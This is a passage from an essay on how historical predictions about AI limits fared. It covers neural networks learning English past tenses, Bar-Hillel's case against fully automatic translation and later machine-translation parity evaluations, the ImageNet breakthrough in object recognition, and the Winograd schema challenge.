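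They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept back a tenth for the final test. On these unseen verbs, the network got 98.9% of the regular ones right and 28.6% of the irregular ones. The low score on irregular verbs is understandable, because someone who has never heard the past tense of "throw" has every reason to say "throwed", and the network made that kind of error. Most of the unseen irregulars it got right were familiar verbs with a prefix, such as "retold", though it also produced "slung", presumably from "flung" and "clung". It produced no blends like "ated". A program that learns explicit rules got every unseen regular verb right but no irregular verb, not even those in its training data.

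The same kind of network could also learn four verb endings at once, which sped up its learning of the past tense. This answered Pinker and Prince's complaint that the 1986 model couldn't share patterns between endings. Unlike children, the network did not go through a general stage of regularising verbs it used to get right, though it did switch back and forth on individual verbs, between forms like "clinged" and "clung", before settling.

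### Invented words

A network can get real verbs right without generalising as people do. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had asked people for the past tense of made-up verbs such as "rife", which might become "rifed" or "rofe". Kirov and Cotterell compared the network's probability for each form with how often people gave it. The rank correlation was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, a little higher than the rule-learning program's 0.35 and 0.36.

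These figures came from a single trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained 20 networks that differed in their random starting weights or used a slightly different list of verbs. All learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlation for regular forms ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Each network might be like one person, who needn't resemble the average, so Corkery and colleagues pooled the answers of 50 networks. This raised the correlation for regular forms to 0.45 but left it at 0.19 for irregular ones. The older rule-learning program did best on six of eight measures of the match.

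Stopping training early improved the match to people, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50 after ten passes. But the networks then got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right. Adults know nearly all of those verbs and still prefer "-ed" for most made-up ones, and the networks couldn't do both.

Large language models are trained on far more text, and some do well on simpler tests. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked models and people for the plurals of invented nouns in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. Five of the six models, including GPT-4 and Grok 3, were about as accurate as people overall and more accurate in English, though some of the human errors were typing mistakes. All the correct answers were regular plurals, so the results can't show whether the models used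 a rule or copied similar words.

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) chose a case where the two explanations differ. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ness" or "-ity". Adjectives in "-ish" almost always take "-ness", but those in "-ous" and "-ive" vary. Hofmann and colleagues fitted two simple programs to words from the training text of GPT-J, an older open model. One was the rule learner from the past-tense studies, and the other worked by analogy, choosing the ending used by the most similar stored words. They checked which program better predicted GPT-J's choices for invented adjectives.

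For the regular classes, the programs matched GPT-J equally well. For adjectives in "-ous", the best version of the analogy program agreed with GPT-J 70% of the time and the best version of the rule program 66%. The gap for "-ive" was smaller and not statistically significant. GPT-J was also more confident about nouns it had seen often, even in the most regular classes, which would be unexpected if it formed them afresh by rule. Hofmann and colleagues took this to exclude rules altogether, which seems too strong, because a model could store familiar words and still use something like a rule for new ones. But the results do favour analogy where English is irregular.

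People may rely on analogy too, but apparently not in the same way as language models. On the invented adjectives in "-ous", GPT-4 agreed with the majority of 22 English speakers 40% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An analogy program that counted each known word once, however common, reached 64%. Hofmann and colleagues think language models give common words too much influence on new ones.

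Spanish is a harder test. In the verb *poner* ("to put"), the "g" of *pongo* ("I put") also appears throughout the subjunctive, as in *ponga*, but not in *pones* ("you put"). In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five kinds of small transformer on Spanish verbs. The better ones learned from real verbs that the "I" form and the subjunctive share a stem. With invented verbs, they extended the special stem across the subjunctive but not to the "I" form, where people extended it most readily. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) reports that transformers used the irregular pattern more than Spanish speakers did, especially for invented verbs that resembled real irregular ones, which again suggests that they work by analogy.

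None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, so they can't rule out that newer models generalise more like people. But GPT-4 was further from human judgments on the variable adjectives than the much smaller GPT-J, so greater size alone may not help.

### Performance and the theory of human language

The dispute about performance is over. It lasted 30 years from Pinker and Prince's critique to Kirov and Cotterell's direct test, or 28 if one counts similar networks that did very well at inflecting words in a 2016 competition. Pinker and Prince were right about most of the 1986 model's faults but wrong to attribute so many of them to neural networks in general, since a network that kept sounds in order and had more layers avoided them without explicit rules.

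A network's score on unseen verbs doesn't show whether people use a rule to form the past tense. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, listed what each theory predicts. If people have a separate rule, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, its use shouldn't depend on a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule while sparing memory for irregular verbs. The network account predicts the opposite on all three points. The evidence has to come from children and patients, and it is disputed. Some studies found patients with selective trouble with regular or irregular verbs, but others questioned those results.

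After 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was "not clear who 'won' the debate", though they credited the 1986 model with turning research towards the statistics of the language people hear. The later networks make it harder to argue that regular behaviour must come from an explicit rule. They don't show that people lack such a rule, and their answers on invented words are a reason to doubt that the networks work the way people do.

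## Was fully automatic high-quality translation impossible?

A generation before the past-tense dispute, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that computers, lacking knowledge of the world, would not translate as well as people do. He was reacting to widespread optimism that began with a public demonstration.

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating Russian into English. The system had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings and used six rules, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. An operator who knew no Russian entered sentences, most of them about organic chemistry, and the machine printed lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other.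 But he forecast that computers might be translating important kinds of text in "five, perhaps three, years". The story made the front page of the *New York Times*.

In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) told the major American machine translation groups to give up on "fully automatic, high quality translation". By high quality he meant the standard of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and he was comparing only averages. He knew the field well. In 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation, and in autumn 1958 he visited nearly all the major American groups. He estimated that by the end of that year the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 people full-time and cost three million dollars a year.

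### The box and the pen

The argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In its example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages have different words for the two. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out that this pen is the enclosure, unless by some arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example. Human readers work it out without noticing, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

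Many researchers hoped that context would be enough. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, suggested that a reader who sees enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can always tell what it means. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, and that Weaver had no grounds for extending it to machines. Grouping related words in a thesaurus would not help either. A program that picks the French *plume* (a writing pen) because an inkstand is nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

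When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why the machine couldn't be given the knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which was "utterly chimerical", because the facts that people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

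He had no idea how common such sentences were, and admitted that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But he thought that as long as they turned up sometimes, a translation service that claimed to match a qualified translator would need a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's draft.

Bar-Hillel was more cautious in the appendix of his survey than in the body. In the appendix, he calls fully automatic high-quality translation a dream that will not come true "in the foreseeable future". In the body, he says he has an almost complete demonstration that it is unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of unaided machine translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He left out literary translation, which he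 said he wasn't qualified to discuss. The appendix's claim has held up much better than the other two.

### The premise that failed

The argument has four premises:

1. To translate as well as a person, a machine must resolve ambiguities like the one in "pen".
2. Some of these ambiguities depend on facts that the text doesn't contain.
3. A machine can have such facts only if people write them down for it, along with a method for drawing inferences from them.
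4. Nobody can do this for everything a reader knows.

The first two premises still look right, and nobody has refuted the fourth. The Cyc project began writing down common-sense knowledge by hand in 1984, and decades of work didn't produce a good translator. The third premise failed because neural networks acquired usable knowledge of the world from text, without anyone writing that knowledge down for them as facts.

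A network that learns to predict words might be trained on text that mentions toddlers climbing out of pens, people clicking pens, and toys lying in pens. It will predict badly if it treats all of these as the same thing, so training adjusts its weights until it handles "pen" differently depending on the surrounding words. A finite set of weights, with no list of facts about sizes, can then give sensible predictions for sentences that nobody has written before, which Bar-Hillel's point about the chairs seemed to rule out. Weaver was therefore closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel allowed, although most of the words that settle the meaning of "pen" are in other people's texts, not in the one about John.

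Bar-Hillel had considered machines that learn. In 1962 he called speculation about using them for translation premature at best, and at worst "the free flight of fantasy at its wildest recklessness". "Premature" was fair, since the perceptrons of the time had one layer of trainable weights. But his argument was about every imaginable program, so it had to cover programs that learn, even if he found them fantastic.

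Today's language models correctly interpret the sentence about the box. This is weak evidence of their ability, because the example has been in textbooks for decades and their training data surely includes discussions of it. Better evidence comes from new texts and from the pronoun puzzles that later researchers built on the same principle.

### From rules to networks

For a while, events seemed to support Bar-Hillel. In 1964 the US government agencies that paid for machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. Its 1966 report found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending on linguistics and on tools for human translators. American funding for machine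 translation largely stopped for more than a decade.

In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM stopped writing rules and estimated probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate an English sentence e, their approach looks for the French sentence f with the highest value of

P(f) × P(e | f).

P(f) is how likely the sentence is as French, and P(e | f) is how likely it is that its English counterpart would be e. Take "in the pen", with invented numbers. Suppose that *stylo*, a writing pen, corresponds to "pen" with probability 0.9. *Parc*, which can mean a playpen but usually means a park, corresponds to "pen" with probability 0.01. Suppose too that after *dans le* ("in the") the next word is *parc* with probability 0.001 and *stylo* with probability 0.000005. The scores are

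*parc*: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
*stylo*: 0.000005 × 0.9 = 0.0000045.

The program picks *parc* and gets Bar-Hillel's sentence right because French people often write about being in the park. If it used only those three words, it would also choose *parc* for ink in a pen. Bar-Hillel said this sort of trick would fail on the next example. Real statistical systems, including one Google put online in 2006, used longer phrases and much better estimates, but they still relied mostly on a few neighbouring words.

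Neural translation removed that restriction. In 2014, groups at Google and in Montreal trained encoder-decoder networks to read a whole sentence before translating it, and the Montreal group added attention. Google moved its public service to a neural system in 2016, after raters found that it made about 60% fewer errors than the statistical system on simple, isolated sentences. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Large language models built on the transformer translate well even though most of their training data is ordinary text rather than pairs of translations.

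### The claim of parity in 2018

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time, on a set of about 2,000 sentences prepared by the organisers of an annual translation competition.

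Two groups re-examined the result within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with a human translation, both as single sentences and as whole articles. For single sentences, the translators judged that the machine conveyed the meaning better 50% of the time and the human 41%, not a significant difference. For whole articles, they chose the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same organisation two different names, which readers can notice only when they see more than one sentence. The translators found the human versions more fluent in both conditions.

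Antonio Toral and colleagues noticed that about half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the original language, so it is easier to translate back into English. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation was clearly better. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than other raters did.

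The same thing happened the following year, when the competition's results suggested that machines had equalled or beaten people in three translation directions. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) repeated the evaluation with more context and more proficient raters, and upheld only the claim of parity from English into German. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) cast doubt on even that claim. It had professional translators mark individual errors in the 2020 competition's English–German and Chinese–English translations. Unlike the crowd workers, they clearly preferred the human versions.

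So the parity claims of these years mostly reflected weak tests. The tests then improved, and several years later machine translation matched human translation on those too.

### Human translators in the annual competition

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the competition. Each year its organisers collect recent texts, commission human translations, and have people judge these alongside the machines' output without being told which are human. In one method, MQM, annotators mark every error with its type and severity. A newer and cheaper method, ESA, drops the error types and adds an overall score from 0 to 100.

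In *REBEAL* (November 2026), Kim, Park and Kim reexamined the MQM results for 2022 to 2024. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024.

| Year | Languages | Rank of the human translation | Human segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
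| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

(Two ranks mean that there were two human translations.)

The change is striking, but it covers only nine campaigns, and the quality of the human translations depends on the agency that supplied them. The 2023 human translation from Chinese to English probably ranked twelfth because it was poor. In 2024, an automatic check gave the human Hindi translations a low score. The agency insisted that they were flawless, but human judges later placed them well below the best machine translations.

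The 2024 ESA results are more favorable to human translators. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations were in the winning cluster, the top group that the judgments can't reliably separate, in seven of 11 language pairs. The German and Spanish translations that rank between sixth and ninth in the table were all in that cluster. The discrepancy may be due partly to different annotators and methods, and partly to so many systems being close to the top that a translation could come eighth on average and still be about as good as the first. The best English–Spanish systems were nearly flawless. Machine translation still "is Not Solved Yet", according to the paper's subtitle.

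For 2025 the organisers deliberately chose harder texts. The human translations did not recover ground, although they should have if people cope better than machines with difficult material. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) placed them in the winning cluster in only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall.

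In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) then had professional translators judge some of the English–Japanese material again. Gemini scored above the human translation in all four versions of the experiment. When the judges saw one translation at a time, Gemini led by 80.4 to 75.5. When they could compare four at once, it led by only 82.5 to 81.1, which it seems safest to call a draw.

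By 2026 the organisers no longer treated unaided human translation as the standard. WMT (2026) planned to encourage its translators to start from machine drafts, and to do without human translations for many language pairs. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in that year's evaluation, 49.1% of them major. This total combines weak and strong systems, so it is limited evidence about the best ones, but it does show that systems can still make many mistakes on the new test. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, calls an expanded version of the 2024 test mostly "solved" and the 2026 one significantly harder.

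*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic system to score all the entries in the 2026 competition, including two that involved human translators. Machine drafts corrected by people got the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. This ranking is weaker evidence than human judgments would be, because an automatic scorer may simply give polished text higher scores.

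### Does machine translation still need a post-editor?

Bar-Hillel's test was whether a machine could match an average qualified translator without a post-editor. Machines can now do this for the best-served languages and the kinds of text that WMT uses. If 2024 is the date they first managed it, it took 64 years. The claim that this would never happen was wrong, but it did not happen in the foreseeable future, by any ordinary meaning of the phrase, as had also been claimed. However, Bar-Hillel mostly had Russian scientific papers in mind, and WMT did not test translation from Russian in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

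A post-editor can still improve the result. On the scale that Zouhar and colleagues used, 65 to 80 means a translation needs light proofreading, and 85 or more means it needs little or none. The average scores of Gemini and the human translator were mostly between these two ranges. The 2026 ranking also suggests that the best translations come from a machine and a person together. Bar-Hillel had expected this combination to match human translators, and sometimes to beat them, because the machine's draft might contain possibilities that a translator would overlook.

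Averages also hide the errors that matter most. In 1960 Bar-Hillel warned against output that reads smoothly but is sometimes wrong, which he called low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". This still describes well how language models fail. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models revise their own translations of stories. Human judges preferred the revisions for fluency 98% of the time, but were much more divided on whether they were more faithful to the original. When the models revised without seeing the original, accuracy often fell. A reader who doesn't know the source language would notice only the improved fluency, so it is still sensible to have a person check a translated contract or medical leaflet.

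Literary translation is harder to assess than the competition's results suggest. Kocmi and colleagues found that literary texts were the easiest kind to translate in 2025 and that speech was the hardest, probably because the systems worked from faulty transcripts. But the English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had selected the news and speech for difficulty but not the story. A good score on it doesn't show that a machine could translate a novel valued mainly for its style. Leading systems in the competition also still had trouble with non-standard spelling and grammar, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

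The largest remaining gap is in languages with little written text. WMT added several to its 2026 competition, including Northern Sámi and two languages of Italy, Ladin and Ligurian. A model can learn from English that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so world knowledge is probably not the main difficulty. But the model still has to learn the Ladin word for a playpen, and very few texts may contain it.

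## Why did many researchers doubt that networks could learn to recognise objects?

Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write down any knowledge of the world that a machine used. Before 2012, most vision researchers similarly assumed that people had to design the *features*, the properties of an image that a program measures. A typical feature recorded the directions of the edges in a small patch of a photograph. A program might match every patch to one of 4,000 standard patches, count how often each occurred and pass the counts to a classifier, the only part trained on labelled examples. Yann LeCun, who had trained networks to read handwritten digits in the 1980s, wanted networks to learn the features too. LeCun (2010) complained that the "time-honored approach" avoided the question of how a machine could learn what to look for.

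*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network that changed most minds. In a prologue to a 2017 reprint, the three wrote that most vision researchers had assumed a network would never learn to classify objects in natural images just from pictures and their names. But they were describing their opponents, years after their own network had succeeded. Jitendra Malik, a leading vision researcher who counted himself among the sceptics, remembered a milder doubt about practicality, which an experiment could settle. He and his colleagues hadn't expected networks to compete with hand-designed features, and he had told Hinton that only results on the real-world datasets they used would convince them.

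Another objection, which would have applied even to a network with a perfect score, was that neural networks offered no insight into how to design a vision system. The leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues in 2012, and Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the rejection to this objection. Karpathy's *Feature Learning Escapades* (2014) mentions LeCun's public letter to the conference as a famous example of the trouble deep learning papers had there.

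The doubters had evidence for their view. Hand-designed features usually did better than networks did on photographs of everyday objects. Networks with many layers had been very hard to train in the 1980s, and many researchers concluded that training from random weights would get stuck in poor solutions. In May 2008, LeCun's slides *Deep Learning* still listed as an open question which algorithm could train a network as deep as the visual system, perhaps ten layers. Labelled photographs were also scarce, and typical collections held tens of thousands. Karpathy recalls that when he worked on deep learning at Google in 2011, most of the excitement was about learning from images without labels.

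Schmidhuber notes in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that a group of networks had already made half as many errors as people in a 2011 contest in recognising traffic signs. But signs of the same type are designed to look alike, so this was weak evidence that networks could recognise cats or chairs, which vary more.

In 2011, Andrej Karpathy, then a student, doubted that programs would get past 85 to 90% accuracy at sorting the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. The best program at the time got about 80% right. Karpathy had sorted 400 of the photographs himself and got about 94% right, as he reported in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*. In 2015 he added a note acknowledging that programs had reached 95%.

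### Telling cats from dogs

Microsoft researchers relied on the weakness of vision programs to keep automated software out of websites. Their test, Asirra, showed 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked the user to pick out the cats. Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007) reported in *Asirra* that people could pass 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. They expected computers to have at most a 1 in 54,000 chance, "barring a major advance in machine vision". Blind guessing succeeds once in 4,096 tries, so this figure presumably includes extra safeguards. John Douceur told a reporter that the task was "wildly hard" for software because the animals' positions, the lighting and the backgrounds varied.

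Golle broke the test within months, without a major advance. By March 2008, Golle had trained support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, on measurements of colour and texture (*Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*, 2008). They identified 82.7% of the animals correctly, which gives a chance of 0.827¹², or about 10%, of getting 12 in a row right. According to the published version of the paper, Elson and colleagues had put the chance for a machine-vision attack at 0.2%, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy per photograph.

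*Cats and Dogs* (Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2012) reached 92.9% accuracy with detectors for the animals' faces, again using hand-designed features. When the contest website Kaggle turned the task into a competition in 2013, BigDATAwire still quoted Golle's figure as the state of the art. Pierre Sermanet, a former student of LeCun, won with a neural network (KDnuggets, *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*, 2014).

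| Year | Method | Photographs correct | Chance of getting 12 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Colour and texture | 82.7% | 10% |
| 2012 | Hand-designed face detectors | 92.9% | 41% |
| 2014 | Neural network | 98.9% | 88% |

Other methods had therefore overcome this claimed limit before anyone applied deep learning to it. Sermanet's network also did not match people. It classified 98.9% of single photographs correctly, while the human figure of 99.6% is for whole sets of 12, which implies that people get more than 99.9% of single photographs right.

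### The ImageNet contest

Malik's condition, success on real photographs, needed a larger test. Fei-Fei Li's group had built ImageNet, a collection of millions of web photographs labelled by online workers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes an annual contest that used part of the collection from 2010. Entrants had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, while the main earlier contest had 20 categories and, in 2010, fewer than 20,000 photographs. Each test photograph had one official label, but many showed several objects, so a program could make five guesses. The *top-5 error* is the share of photographs for which all five guesses are wrong.

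Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a *convolutional* network, a design from the 1980s. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a square of 11 by 11 pixels, and the network reuses the same set of weights, called a filter, across the image. With three colours per pixel, a filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, so the layer's 96 filters have about 35,000. If each of the layer's 290,400 units had its own weight for each of the 150,528 input numbers, the layer would need almost 44 billion weights. The whole network had 60 million weights in eight layers.

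AlexNet's top-5 error in the 2012 ImageNet competition was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of them first trained on a larger part of ImageNet. A single network had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight points.

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several of the ingredients separately.

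| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Units that output 0 for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, in place of a smooth curve | A smaller network trained six times faster |
| A larger network on two graphics processors, compared with half as many filters on one | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Scaling down a unit's output when similar units are active | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Averaging the answers for ten versions of each test photograph | Top-5 error 1.3 points lower |
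| First training on 15 million photographs, with one more layer | Top-5 error 1.6 points lower |
| Removing one of the middle layers | First guess wrong about 2 points more often |

None of these effects comes near the margin of victory. The most important ingredients are harder to quantify, because the network would hardly have worked without them. Graphics processors, built for video games, made training fast enough to finish in five or six days. The 1.2 million labels were enough to make a large network worthwhile, but not enough to stop it from memorising them. Each label picks one of 1,000 categories, which takes about 10 bits, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits for 60 million weights.

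Two changes to training reduced how much the network memorised its training photographs. The program cut slightly smaller pictures out of each photograph at random and sometimes mirrored them, which gave up to 2,048 versions of each. In two of the layers, it also switched off a random half of the units at every training step, so that no unit could rely on particular other units. This method is called *dropout*. Leaving out either change made the network overfit badly, meaning that it did much better on its training photographs than on new ones.

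Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much of the credit to the pioneers who had spent years developing convolutional networks, but wrote that Li's group had supplied "the essential missing ingredient", a large enough set of labelled photographs. The sceptics had been largely right about the networks of the 1990s, which had too little data and computing power, but wrong to expect that more of both wouldn't be enough. The 2012 network also trained well from random weights, despite fears that training would get stuck in poor solutions. Malik remembered that researchers who saw the result at the workshop still had those fears, and also worried about whether other groups could repeat it. Within a year or two, researchers had repeated it and extended it to locating objects in a scene.

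Karpathy was more surprised that researchers could remove the network's last layer, use the rest as a ready-made set of features, and beat the best existing methods on many other image datasets. This is good evidence that the network had learned something useful about images in general, not just how to sort ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

### Better than one trained person

By 2014 the winning network, Google's GoogLeNet, had a top-5 error of 6.7%. Russakovsky and colleagues compared it with two people, who used a web page that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example photographs each. The first person practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 with an error of 5.1%. The second practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second person's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list. Karpathy, who built the page, wrote that reaching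 5.1% took "a lot of training".

In 2015 Microsoft announced that its network had beaten people at this task for the first time. Its error was 4.94%. The "human level" it passed was the score of one person on one sample, and the standard error of that score is

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points. The network's lead of 0.16 points is much smaller than that, so a tie is a fairer description. On the 204 photographs that both people had labelled, at least one of them was right about all but 2.4%.

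The comparison also favoured machines. More than a third of the first person's errors were confusions between similar kinds of animal, such as breeds of dog, compared with only 7% of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet more often failed on small or thin objects, on photographs with colour filters, and on drawings, statues and toys. None of the first person's errors were due to an object being small or being a drawing, statue or toy. People who can't name 120 breeds of dog can still recognise a dog, so a low error on ImageNet is only partial evidence that a network recognises objects as well as people do.

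### New photographs, odd poses and altered images

If a network has learned to recognise objects, it should also recognise them in new photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this with a new set of photographs, collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. The accuracy of a wide range of models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models that scored best on the old test also scored best on the new one, so researchers had probably not just tuned their networks to the old photographs. More likely, the new photographs were slightly harder, and this was enough to cause many more errors.

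Unusual poses caused a larger drop. ObjectNet, also from 2019, consists of photographs of household objects that people deliberately turned over or put in odd places. Leading models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Changes too small to see could also fool networks. In the best-known example, from 2014, GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After Ian Goodfellow and colleagues slightly changed the pixels, it labelled the image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

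Some of the apparent errors come from mistakes in the tests. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers commonly use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the photographs showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five wrong labels among their 1,500 photographs, so they may have marked some correct answers by both people and machines as errors.

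Volkov and colleagues also estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 photographs in the 2019 replication are mislabelled. That might explain some of the drop, though the original test had many wrong labels too. For ObjectNet, they estimate that at least 436 of 18,574 photographs are mislabelled, which is far too few to explain a drop of 40 points.

They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, a model trained on captioned images, on both sets. From their figures, both models gave the official label for about 58% of the ObjectNet photographs and 60% of those in the replication. This evidence about poses is indirect, and the comparison is rough because the categories differ, but it suggests that unusual poses are less of an obstacle than they were in 2019.

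Models still recognise drawings and toys less accurately, though the gap is smaller for general models. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.4's first guess was right for 77.9% of photographs with a single label and for 75.6% of those where the object was a toy, drawing or other imitation. The corresponding figures for EfficientNetV2, a network trained specifically on ImageNet, were 88.8% and 79.0%.

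The best specialist model, EVA-02, got 91.4% of whole photographs right but only 58.0% of pictures cropped tightly around single objects. Google's general model Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. Many of the cropped objects were tiny, which makes the task harder for any system. But EVA-02's 16-point lead disappeared, so much of that lead probably came from using the objects' surroundings. When the crops included as much background as possible without another labelled object, EVA-02's accuracy was still only 77.8%.

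## Did solving the Winograd schemas require common sense?

An image network that relies on the background of a photograph can get the right answer without the ability that the test is for. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of language understanding that he hoped would leave no room for such shortcuts. Like Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box and the pen, it uses ambiguities that people resolve without noticing them. The best-known example is a pair of questions:

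- The trophy won't go into the suitcase because it's too big. Which of the two is too big?
- The trophy won't go into the suitcase because it's too small. Which of the two is too small?

The answer is the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second. Levesque called such a pair a *Winograd schema*, after Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair in 1972. In Winograd's pair, councillors refused demonstrators a permit because they "feared" or "advocated" violence.

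In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) set three conditions for a good schema. People must find the answer obvious. The answer must not follow simply from which words can go together. This rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. The answer also must not be predictable from simple statistics about a large body of text. A racecar that zooms by a school bus "because it was going so fast" fails this condition because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together, but replacing the racecar with a delivery truck fixes the problem.

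Swapping one word also defeats shortcuts that ignore that word, whether they use word order, grammar or how often people write about trophies. A program that always picks the first noun, for example, will answer "the trophy" to both questions and get one wrong. A test contains one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a program using such a shortcut can expect to score 50%, the same as by guessing.

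Levesque and colleagues thought that access to a large collection of English text "would likely not help much". For the councillors, they called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the two verbs could flip the answer. They believed that a successful program would need commonsense knowledge about space, time, emotions and social life. They thought the most promising approach was to write this knowledge down in a formal language, but if statistics worked better, "so be it". The strongest version of their claim was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking, in the full sense we reserve for people. They preferred the weaker claim that it is doing something we would say shows thinking in people.

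### From guessing to 90%

The only contest took place in 2016. To win the $25,000 prize, a system had to score at least 90% and come within five points of human performance, according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published texts and mostly with two possible answers. Six systems entered and scored between 32% and 48%, though two would have reached 58% without a punctuation problem in the input. No system qualified for the second round, which would have used actual Winograd schemas, so the organisers never ran it.

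Most of the entrants had written down knowledge by hand, but only what the published examples needed. A program from 2019 shows why this approach stalled. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the program solved 84% of the schemas when people analysed the sentences and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when software did both.

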